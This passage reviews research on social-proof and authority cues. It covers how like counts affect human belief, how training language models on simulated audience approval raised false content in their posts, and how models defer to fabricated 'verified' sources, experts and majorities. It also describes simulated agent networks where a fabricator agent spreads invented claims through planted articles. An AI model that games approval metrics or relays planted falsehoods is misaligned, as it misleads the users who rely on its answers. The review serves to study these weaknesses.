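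Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines with no engagement or with low, medium or high engagement counts. The counts had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were or how willing they were to share them. Labels giving ChatGPT's verdict on a headline's accuracy had a strong effect on both. Hoq and colleagues suggest that counts may seem arbitrary outside a familiar platform.

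In *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026) found that like counts affected belief. They showed people obscure statements, such as "Women get hiccups more often than men", in the style of Instagram posts. Their model estimates that a typical participant judged new statements true about 57 per cent of the time when they had at least 20,000 likes, and about 49 per cent when they had 2,000 or fewer. In a separate group that saw no likes, the figure was about 55 per cent. This suggests that low counts reduced belief more than high counts increased it, though comparisons between the groups are less precise.

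Repetition mattered far more than likes. When participants had read a statement earlier in the session, they judged it true nearly 90 per cent of the time, whatever its like count. Ranking could therefore increase belief indirectly, by showing people the same claim several times.

Likes also slightly raised belief in news posts and willingness to share them in the three experiments in *How might a dislike option affect how people evaluate and engage*, which had 1,084 participants. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman, 2026) combined 18 earlier studies and found that, on average, cues about the source raised credibility by 0.41 standard deviations, while social cues raised it by 0.19. The social figure is consistent with small effects from likes, but it isn't a good estimate of them because it rests on only eight results,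 some of which concern other features, such as how recently someone updated a post.

| Study | Comparison | What people did | What people believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salganik and colleagues | Download counts or none | Popular songs gained a larger share of downloads | Not applicable |
| Muchnik and colleagues | One false upvote or none | Next viewer 32% more likely to vote for the comment | Not measured |
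| Avram and colleagues | High or low counts | Shared unreliable news more and checked it less | Not measured |
| Epstein and colleagues | Counts or none | Shared more true news relative to false | Not measured |
| Chan and colleagues | Counts or none, and different positions | Position mattered, counts did not | No significant effect on trust |
| Shen and Sood | Added stars or none | No detectable change in downloads | Not measured |
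| Hoq and colleagues | No counts up to high counts | No significant effect on willingness to share | No significant effect |
| Stump and colleagues | High or low likes | Not measured | New statements with few likes seemed less true |

None of these experiments tested view counts. A view doesn't imply approval, so it is probably a weaker cue than a like. But operators can also buy artificial views, and a platform may use them to rank content, regardless of how readers interpret them.

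### Training agents on an audience's approval

Likes can also shape what people and agents produce. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) describes likes and shares as rewards that keep human users coming back to a platform. They can reward an agent more directly, because a developer can train it on an audience's reactions.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different characters, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most characters preferred. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

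The researchers compared the trained models with the same models before training, using new items. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean training made no difference. GPT-4o checked the product messages for misrepresentation, and the campaign statements and social media posts for disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
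| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

The study's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so training for approval doesn't always increase falsehood. The abstract also combines results from different models. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation.

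False claims can't explain most of Qwen's gain on social media. If training made an extra 3 per cent of posts false, and all of those posts won instead of half of them, that would account for only about 1.6 points of the 7.5-point rise in win rate. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of a livelier style. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote that the bombing had killed 80. The simulated readers saw only the posts, so they couldn't check the number against the article, and the training did not penalise the error.

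The audiences were simulated, which limits what the results show about real social media. When El and Zou asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches, the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), which closely matches the simulation. El and Zou did not run a similar test with human voters or social media users, whose choices may differ from GPT-4o mini's.

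### When agents vote for one another

Votes can also affect agents without further training, for instance on Moltbook, where agents upvote one another's posts. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, studied this by simulating 12 agents with different personas. Over six rounds, the agents wrote short posts about platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content, and voted on one another's posts. The researchers ran 448 trials with seven models.

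Usman and Williamson compared trials in which each agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the other agents' likes, with trials in which agents saw only the topic. The ranked feed made the wording of the agents' final posts slightly more alike, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made opposing views a little less likely to survive among the smaller models, but the result for the larger models was inconclusive. Usman and Williamson acknowledge that the comparison mixes the effect of seeing other agents' posts with the effect of ranking them. Separating the two would require a feed in random order.

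Usman and Williamson also tested whether four hostile accounts would change the agents' opinions more than one. They found no reliable difference. On a seven-point scale, four accounts moved opinions 0.06 points more than one in the smaller models and 0.04 points less in the larger ones.

This result provides little evidence about the effect of a visible crowd. Each agent saw exactly one hostile post per round, whether it came from the same account every time or from one of four, so no agent saw several hostile accounts agreeing in the same feed. The hostile posts were also guaranteed a place in the feed without needing votes. Usman and Williamson fixed the number of viewings to isolate the effect of using several sources. This ruled out a larger audience, which was the main advantage that five fake votes gave the rumour on the Marlow Falls forum.

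## Do the same cues sway AI models?

Claims about experts and majorities often sway language models too. In experiments so far, they have generally followed experts and "verified" sources more readily than majorities, but models differ widely.

Cues that sway a chatbot can affect people who never see them, because chatbots now search the web, summarise what they find and choose products for their users. Suppose a chatbot repeats the claim in the Marlow Falls post because the post quotes Dr Varga, the invented toxicologist. A resident who asks about the tap water may read only that it contains lead, and can't discount a source the answer leaves out. Anyone spreading the rumour then has to sway one model instead of thousands of residents, perhaps by planting a web page where the model will search.

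### When should a model defer?

A model can reasonably change its answer because of a source, since sources can contain information the model lacks, such as this month's test results. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) gives a rule for questions with two possible answers. The model should switch to the source's answer if the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its first answer.

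Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure that the water is safe, and an independent source that is right 90 per cent of the time calls it unsafe. The chance that the model is right and the source wrong is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent. The chance that the source is right and the model wrong is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, so the model should change its answer. If the source is right only 70 per cent of the time, the figures are 24 and 14 per cent, and the model should keep its answer.

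In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) likewise judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, because credible evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer. Most of the experiments below count how often models follow a source that the researchers know is wrong, so a high count could reflect reasonable trust in a source that looked reliable.

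*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) provides a clearer test by using a source with no value. Models from the Gemma and Qwen families were given questions with four options, along with the choice of a "predictor" that was supposedly right 25 per cent of the time. That is no better than chance, so its choice should have made no difference, but both models shifted substantially towards it. They did so even when the prompt put the predictor's success rate at 0 per cent, which should have ruled its choice out.

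### A source's word against a user's

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned 45 to 88 per cent of the initially correct answers. The seven were GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and five open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. The exception was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

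Kumar and Chopra checked that the source mattered, and not just the mention of another answer, by keeping the wrong answer fixed and varying only how they described its source. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and attribution to a "verified source" changed the most.

Anyone can call a source verified, and the models had no way to check that label. Still, a model that often gets trivia wrong has some reason to trust a source described this way, since it can't tell which of its first answers were correct.

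Kumar and Chopra also attributed the same wrong answers to a user who claimed to be an expert and said they were "pretty sure". Most models followed the verified source more often than the user, though "verified" also sounds more certain than "pretty sure". The researchers then looked inside the open models to see whether deferring to a source and agreeing with a user were the same process.

As a model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations over many prompts that contain a source's endorsement, and again over the same prompts without it. The difference between the two averages, called a direction, captures how an endorsement typically changes the activations. Researchers can add this direction to a prompt's activations to imitate an endorsement, or remove it to test whether a real endorsement still sways the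 model.

Kumar and Chopra calculated one direction for sources and another for users. The table shows, in percentage points, how removing each one changed how often three models followed wrong answers.

| Model | Direction removed | Following a wrong source | Following a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
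| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the source direction mainly stopped models from following sources, and removing the user direction mainly stopped them from following users. But in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. The two directions are also nearly parallel, and Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly encode that somebody has endorsed an answer, and only to a small degree who. They could not separate the effects in a fourth model, OLMo-2, and their methods had no reliable effect on Gemma 4.

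Shapira and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When a user and an apparently reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. The results changed little whether the prompt said the user or only a private grader would see the answer. Both findings are evidence against the common explanation that models agree with users to please them.

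Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. But it also adopted a trustworthy source's answer only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right, so Opus 5's resistance also made it miss corrections. When Shapira and colleagues disabled a tiny set of internal connections in open models that supported agreement with users, the models also became less responsive to reliable sources.

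These findings are compatible if models process endorsements from sources and users through mostly the same mechanisms. Training a model to resist pressure from users could then leave it vulnerable to a page's own claim to be verified, or make it too resistant to both users and sources, depending on which mechanisms the training changes.

### Purple grass

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied what makes a model answer from its prompt rather than from what it learned in training. They described grass to the models as "definitely purple" or reported an "unverified rumor" that it was purple, then asked what colour it was. They tested four small open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families.

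The researchers found a direction for authority by comparing confident and doubtful wordings of true statements, such as that grass is green, and then applied it to false statements. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction to false claims worded as rumours raised the rate at which the model repeated them from 14 to 76 per cent. Subtracting it from false claims worded confidently lowered the rate from 90 to 6 per cent.

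Large artificial changes can move a model in ways that ordinary text doesn't, so Shih and colleagues also swapped the naturally occurring amount of authority between matching prompts, giving the rumour the confident claim's value and vice versa. They report that this closed 68 per cent of the gap between the two wordings in Qwen, 56 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in OLMo. But their measure adds the effects of the two swaps, so a single swap closed only about half as much on average. The direction therefore accounts for part of the models' choice, but not most of it.

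Shih and colleagues also calculated separate directions for authoritative wording, credible sources, cited evidence and consensus. In Qwen and Llama, each direction made the model more likely to believe claims that came with the other kinds of cue. For example, a direction derived from statements about what most people think also increased belief in claims from a named source. This suggests that the models partly convert headcounts, credentials and citations into one general signal of how far to trust a claim. By contrast, expressing more confidence, by changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain", had almost no effect on Qwen.

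The shared signal may be largely specific to one type of question. When the researchers used the direction from the colour questions on questions about what objects are made of, it closed 9 per cent of the gap, while a direction derived from the materials questions closed 57 per cent. Answering "purple" isn't always a mistake, since someone who supplies a story about purple grass may want an answer that fits the story.

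### An expert against a majority

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, compared authority and consensus cues directly. They gave four models difficult multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, and added either "A subject expert chose option X" or "Most people who saw this question chose option X", with X being the same wrong option in both. When a model had first answered a question correctly, it switched to the wrong option 41.1 per cent of the time after the expert sentence and 12.5 per cent after the majority sentence.

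Preferring the expert is sensible, because most people don't know the answers to hard exam questions. With an irrelevant sentence added, the models answered 49.9 per cent of the questions correctly. That rose to 84.9 per cent when the expert was right and fell to 30.0 per cent when the expert was wrong. On those figures, the sentence about the expert would improve the models' accuracy as long as experts were right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Genuine experts should easily manage that, but anyone can make up a sentence about an expert.

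Ravikiran and Vohra also described the source of the wrong answer as being right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. A sensible model would follow the source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

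Gemma and Claude responded in roughly the right way. GPT-5.4 rarely followed the source, whatever its quality, which protects it from bad sources but could also make it ignore good ones. Qwen followed a poor source as readily as an excellent one.

### Wrong majorities

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, ran a version of Asch's conformity experiments on 12 open models. They showed each model pictures of lines, coloured squares or dots, and asked which of two options matched a reference. They used only pictures that the model always got right on its own, then added a list of wrong answers from other "participants". Most models gave the wrong answer more often as the number of participants grew to ten, and some gave it almost every time.

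Describing the participants as scientists, judges or policemen increased conformity by about 15 per cent on average, while calling them children or chatbots reduced it. Policemen have no special skill at matching colours, so the models seem to have responded to status as well as relevant expertise. Even a small share of correct answers in the list made the models much less likely to conform, as Asch found with people.

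Following the group would be reasonable if ten people had looked at the picture independently, but nothing in the prompt shows that those people exist.

Models may also conform because they are imitating the subjects of Asch's experiments, which their training data may describe. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested three open models on a text version of the line task. When the prompt didn't mention Asch, each followed the group less than 1 per cent of the time. When it announced a replication of the Asch experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83.3 per cent of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer before overriding it. The two Llama models still hardly ever conformed. These models were different from those in the picture tests, so Bose's result doesn't show that imitation caused the earlier one, but it does make a single conformity rate hard to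 interpret.

More recent models adopt a group's answer mainly when it is plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and 4 families. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times, for example with an adjective describing the destruction of a rainforest. It then chose between set options, with or without a list of other participants who all preferred the same word.

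A group of ten participants made a model 49 percentage points more likely to choose the group's word if the model had sometimes used that word itself. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never used but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Five participants had about as much influence as ten.

When several words fit a blank, a model does no harm by switching to another good one that the group chose. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model far from its original view through small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

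Many of these experiments also asked for an immediate answer, which may exaggerate the problem. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that 12 open models adopted a wrong majority's answer 13.3 per cent of the time when they answered at once, and 6.7 per cent when they first reasoned step by step. In the immediate answers, conformity averaged 16.7 per cent when the majority shared a group label with the model and 7.6 per cent when it didn't. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" had an effect.

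### How a majority can trap a group

De Marzo's other experiments examine whole groups of agents. In one, each agent saw the current choices of all the others and then chose again between two arbitrary options, with no instruction to agree. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while groups running the older GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. ScienceAlert reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still reach agreement in groups of 1,000. Following the majority is harmless when neither option is better, and it can help agents coordinate.

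It becomes a problem when the majority is wrong. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the exercise with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or fossil fuels. One formula described the behaviour of nearly all of them:

$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right)$$

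Here P is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion. The group's current balance, m, runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. The agent's own leaning is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, the agent chooses the first opinion about 69 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group holds the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses the first only about 8 per cent of the time. A large group of such agents that mostly holds the second opinion at the start will therefore tend to keep it, even though each agent leans towards the first.

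De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs could trap Google's Gemma 3 27B in this way, compared with about 30 per cent for the version of ChatGPT they tested. The model's own leaning still mattered, as Gemma agents returned to supporting renewable energy even when nearly all of them started out favouring fossil fuels.

The researchers also showed that agents programmed never to change their opinion could permanently shift a group's opinion, even if they later left. They say a small number of hostile agents can do this, but in their main example they added 35 to a group of 50. The agents also had no memory and exchanged no arguments, so the experiment shows only the influence of how many agents held each opinion. Agents that pass false claims to one another may behave differently.

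### What a sentence is worth to an AI shopper

Suppose two equally good pairs of headphones cost 100 dollars each, and one seller adds "Recommended by audio experts." A chatbot may pick that pair every time, but this doesn't show how strong its preference is. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the strength by raising the price of the recommended product until a model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, that happened at 119.80 dollars, so the recommendation was worth 19.8 per cent of the original price.

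The researchers used six pairs of headphones matched on price, ratings and specifications. They swapped which product came first and which carried the extra sentence, because GPT-4o tends to favour the first product listed. The table applies the researchers' percentages to the 100-dollar headphones. At each price in the table, the model was as likely to choose the headphones with the sentence as an equivalent pair without it at 100 dollars.

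| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | $100.70 | $100.00 | $100.20 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | $101.30 | $100.00 | $100.40 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | $112.90 | $113.40 | $101.80 |
| "#1 best-selling model", over 100,000 customers | $121.40 | $115.10 | $108.00 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | $119.80 | $114.00 | $101.60 |

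For GPT-4o, social proof was therefore worth 0.7, 1.3, 12.9 and 21.4 per cent as the claim grew stronger. The third sentence has a larger number of customers than the second, but it also adds the word "best-selling", which may explain part of the jump between them.

Measuring a cue's effect in money shows differences that are not visible when prices are equal. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones with the 10,000-customer claim every time, and those with a neutral extra sentence almost every time. But the neutral sentence was worth only 2 per cent of the price. A warning that few were left in stock won 95 per cent of choices at equal prices but was worth 1.6 per cent of the price.

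Like all the models that took prices and descriptions into account, Claude Sonnet favoured the expert-recommended product when prices were equal. Its figures are low because it gave up that product after a small price increase. The measure combines the appeal of a sentence with the model's sensitivity to price, so it is a poor way to rank models by gullibility.

It can be reasonable to pay more for a product that experts recommend or that thousands of people have bought, if the claims are true. The instructions gave the models no reason to doubt them, but sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. GPT-4o took some account of relevance. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 1.9 per cent on a coffee machine, while a recommendation from experts in the relevant field was worth 21.6 per cent.

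In another test, one product's description said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o would accept a price 22.3 per cent higher for the first wording, a preference that is harder to justify because the two statements mean the same thing. Llama 3.3 showed no preference.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10 per cent to more than 26 per cent across the six pairs of headphones. Rewording the instructions shifted the value of strong claims by up to about 8 percentage points. A real shopping agent would also compare many products and might read independent reviews.

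### Misinformation over several turns

A persuader can keep trying after the first cue fails. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six older models yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and hateful language. They then showed the models up to four rounds of arguments for the wrong answer, which GPT-4o had written using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each round, they asked the original question separately, so that a model couldn't pass just by objecting to the argument.

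The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, almost always accepted the misinformation, usually after the first round. GPT-4o mini resisted it on 84 per cent of the general-knowledge questions but only 43 per cent of the medical ones. Larger models were not always more resistant. On average, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted on 49 per cent of questions, compared with 33 per cent for the version ten times its size.

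Telling the model that the persuader was a supervisor had mixed effects. On the general-knowledge questions, it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's resistance from 45 to 32 per cent but raised Mistral 7B's from 9 to 27 per cent. A supervisor has power over subordinates but doesn't necessarily know more about the question, so this tested rank more than expertise. Someone who trains a persuader with a model as its audience could discover which labels work on that model.

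Asking models to state their confidence weakened their resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, although Huang and colleagues had hoped it would make them firmer, as it can with people. Further training on examples of successful persuasion worked much better for some models. It raised GPT-4o mini's resistance from 60 to 99 per cent, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 13 to 14 per cent.

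Every argument in that test supported a false answer, so a model that never changed its mind would have scored 100 per cent. Huang and colleagues checked that the trained models still knew most of the answers, but that doesn't show whether they would accept a correction. A useful test would mix false arguments with true ones. A chatbot that has wrongly told residents of Marlow Falls that their water contains lead should change its answer when someone shows it the town's monthly tests.

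## What happens when agents persuade one another in a network?

False claims can spread through a network of agents and survive after the agent that introduced them has stopped posting. In experiments, agents responded mainly to what a persuader had written and much less to other agents passing it on. Evidence from Moltbook, a public forum for agents, is on a far larger scale but is harder to interpret because people steered some of the accounts.

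Single models often accept a claim when told that experts or a majority believe it. In a network, a model that does so can also become a source for others. An agent that accepts the rumour about lead in Marlow Falls may repeat it in its own words, and the next agent may count that as a second report.

### One round of a simulated debate

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in which one or two agents tried to change the opinions of all the others. The simulations used five networks of 18 to 42 agents, with links copied from real Twitter accounts, and 55 policy statements, such as "The sale of new gas-powered vehicles should be banned by 2035." All the agents in a simulation ran on the same model, either GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

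Each simulation had ten rounds, and the persuader went first in each. It read a feed of up to ten posts with their replies, wrote a private plan, and then posted, commented, liked something or took one of six other actions. The software then froze the feed, and the other agents read it and acted simultaneously, so they could not respond to one another until the next round. An agent could see every post from the accounts it followed, and each post from any other account had a 30 per cent chance of being visible. At the end of each round, the software measured each agent's stance and recorded which posts it had seen.

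To measure the agent's stance, the researchers asked it to choose one of seven answers, from "strongly disagree" (scored 0) to "strongly agree" (scored 1). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they averaged the seven scores, weighted by the probability of each answer, rather than scoring only the answer the agent chose. An agent that put half its probability on "neutral" (0.5) and half on "strongly agree" would score 0.75. This method detects shifts too small to change the agent's answer.

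### A lone persuader, a rival and the agents in between

A lone persuader usually succeeded. In the four sparser networks, 69 to 83 per cent of agents, depending on the model, moved at least 0.1 towards its position. But these agents were undecided or mildly favourable to begin with, since the researchers had set each agent's starting opinion by how close it was to the persuader in the network. None of the agents facing a lone persuader had instructions to disagree.

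In the densest network, only 22 to 52 per cent of agents moved that far. The researchers suggest that messages among the other agents weakened the persuader's influence. A simpler explanation is that the agents were all close to the persuader, so nearly all of them agreed at the start and had less room to move.

With one persuader, opinions generally moved away from the view the model gave when asked about the statement in isolation, but they finished much closer to that view when a second persuader argued the opposite side. Among GPT-4o agents, adding the second persuader raised the share that ended up opposed to the statement from 4.5 to 25.5 per cent, and many more agents wavered between the two sides. Competition therefore limited each persuader's influence but gave more weight to the opinion the model had acquired in training.

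When two persuaders competed, each post an agent saw from one of them was associated with a small shift in that persuader's direction. Agents saw about 50 posts from each side over ten rounds. These shifts added up to between 0.16 and 0.26 towards the persuader who supported the statement, and between 0.22 and 0.32 towards the one who opposed it.

Agents with no instruction to persuade also passed on the persuaders' messages. For the persuader against the statement, these relays added a shift of 0.015 to 0.053 over the whole simulation. For the persuader in favour, relays had a detectable effect with only two of the four models. Even the larger relay effect lost statistical significance when the researchers accounted for differences between topics and networks, but regained it when they also accounted for each agent's previous stance.

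None of these figures proves cause and effect, because the researchers did not randomise who saw which posts. With a lone persuader, agents that saw more of its posts did not reliably shift their opinions further, perhaps because most agents saw plenty of them. A small additional test provides better evidence that the content mattered. When the researchers reversed the position of the opening post and changed nothing else, opinions moved the other way in three of the four combinations of model and set-up.

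### What agents planned and what they wrote

The persuaders wrote a plan before each message, and the researchers had GPT-5 mini label both for Cialdini's principles of influence. Social proof appeared in 84.8 per cent of plans but only 49.6 per cent of messages. Commitment, Cialdini's principle of consistency, fell from 90.2 to 74.7 per cent, and authority fell by 8.6 percentage points. The persuaders did not compensate with likes, reposts or follows.

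Some of this gap may come from the labelling. Two people checked a sample of the labels on messages and judged 87.3 per cent of them correct, but they did not check the labels on plans. A vague plan to "show broad support" is easy to label as social proof, even if the message that follows contains only an argument.

Even 49.6 per cent is far above the 15.5 per cent of covert replies on r/ChangeMyView that appealed to what a wider group believes. The two studies defined the technique differently, but the contrast makes sense because an agent addressing a whole network can claim that others are starting to agree. Techniques also varied by subject, with persuaders running on GPT models appealing to authority in 81 per cent of messages about technology policy and 7 per cent of those about cultural norms.

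Only 0.18 per cent of messages from the agents being persuaded stated an outright reversal, though many more crossed from one side to the other on the stance measure. Anyone monitoring only the text would have missed most of these changes. The measure may also register shifts too slight to affect what an agent does.

### How many believers it takes

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how many endorsements an agent needs before it accepts a claim. They told a small Qwen model how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then asked it to adopt the forecast or decline. For a plausible temperature, the probability of adopting passed 50 per cent at 3 peers if they were experts and at about 9.4 if they were unreliable. The model's instructions mattered even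 more, since it followed a single peer when told to be credulous and never adopted the claim when told to be highly sceptical.

The researchers then connected 30 such agents, made a few of them believe a claim and let it spread. They compared networks in which an agent's neighbours tended to know one another with networks whose links were mostly random. Borderline claims reached an average of 67 per cent of agents in the clustered networks and 43 per cent in the random ones. An agent that needs several endorsements is more likely to get them at the same time if the believers are close together. If this holds for online communities, someone with ten fake accounts would persuade more people by using them all in the Marlow Falls forum than by spreading them across the forums of ten towns.

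### False claims that outlast their authors

The Mandela effect is a false memory that many people share, named after the mistaken recollection that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a similar effect in agents. They invented 540 false claims, most of them about things that do not exist, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Rowan or an Amazon division called Project Bindweed. In each trial, one agent, the fabricator, promoted a claim to five "honest" agents that had no instructions to favour it.

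The agents shared a small simulated web, which at first contained only genuine background pages. The fabricator began by sending messages and publishing an article in support of the claim. In each of the next ten rounds, every agent searched the web and saw the top three results. Each agent then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain, and sent a short message to its neighbours. After that, it rewrote its private memory, a note of up to 300 words that it carried into the next round. Any honest agent that had accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in later searches.

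The ten models accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of the claims when asked about them with no other information. After ten rounds, average acceptance was 35 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 40 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 50 per cent for GPT-5.5, 88 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

The choice of fabricator also seems to matter. In the main trials, the fabricator ran on the same model as the agents it was trying to convince. On a sample of 100 claims, replacing it with the small Qwen3-8B cut acceptance by Opus 5 from 47 to 10 per cent and acceptance by GPT-5.5 from 52 to 31 per cent. Stronger models may write more convincing articles, or models may find text in their own style more believable.

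Most of the persuasion came through search. Yu and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-8B agents different combinations of information.

| What the agents could use | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 4.1% |
| Private memory | 6.6% |
| Messages from neighbours | 27.5% |
| Web search | 85.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |

Once agents could search, talking to one another made almost no difference. Acceptance also stayed at 83.1 per cent when the honest agents published nothing, so the fabricator's own articles were enough to sustain it. But the comparison between articles and conversation was uneven, because articles ran to 200 or 300 words and messages to 30 at most.

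Accepting some of these claims is understandable, because companies often release new wristbands and a model's training data cannot include products launched later. Yu and colleagues found that the Qwen models accepted 97.8 per cent of the most plausible claims, but also 82.4 per cent of those classed as impossible. The wording of the "impossible" claims may explain part of the second figure. One is that a 2024 paper identified the largest prime number and claimed there were none above it. There is no largest prime, but a paper could easily make that claim by mistake. Even so, the agents could always answer "uncertain", which was the right answer for an agent that had seen only a single unsupported article.

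In one trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 gave that answer at first, noting that only one source mentioned Project Bindweed and that it needed corroboration. In the next round, its search returned two articles about the division. The agent announced that "two independent sources" confirmed the claim, accepted it and published a third article. Both sources came from the same deception. A Marlow Falls resident who counts five accounts run by one operator as five witnesses makes the same mistake, but the agent had explicitly looked for independent confirmation and thought it had found some.

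### Stopping and correcting a false claim

In trials with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing the fabricator halfway through had almost no effect on how widely the claim was accepted. Five rounds later, acceptance was within 0.8 percentage points of its level when the fabricator was removed. The articles were still online, the agents still had their notes, and nothing new contradicted the claim, so the agents had no reason to reconsider.

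Banerjee and Moghaddas saw the same persistence in their networks, for a somewhat different reason. They kept adding agents that never gave up a given claim until the whole group had adopted it, then gradually removed those agents. The group kept believing the claim because an agent surrounded by believers rarely abandoned it. The least plausible claims took the most pressure to establish, but they too survived once everyone held them.

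Yu and colleagues also compared four countermeasures, again with Qwen3-8B.

| Countermeasure | Claims accepted at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| A reminder to judge independently and assess sources | 79.7% |
| An "official source" label on the genuine pages | 83.4% |
| One article refuting the claim, added after round 5 | 57.1% |
| A platform notice to every agent that the claim is false, sent after round 5 | 27.8% |

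The labels had little chance of working because the genuine pages did not mention the invented product or division, so even an agent that trusted those pages completely would find nothing in them to contradict the claim. The refutation article and the notice addressed the claim directly, and the notice also reached every agent without requiring a search.

The notice's success is only partly reassuring, because the notice was an authority cue. It said that a review had found the claim false, without giving evidence. Every claim in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether agents would have dropped a true claim just as readily after a mistaken or forged notice.

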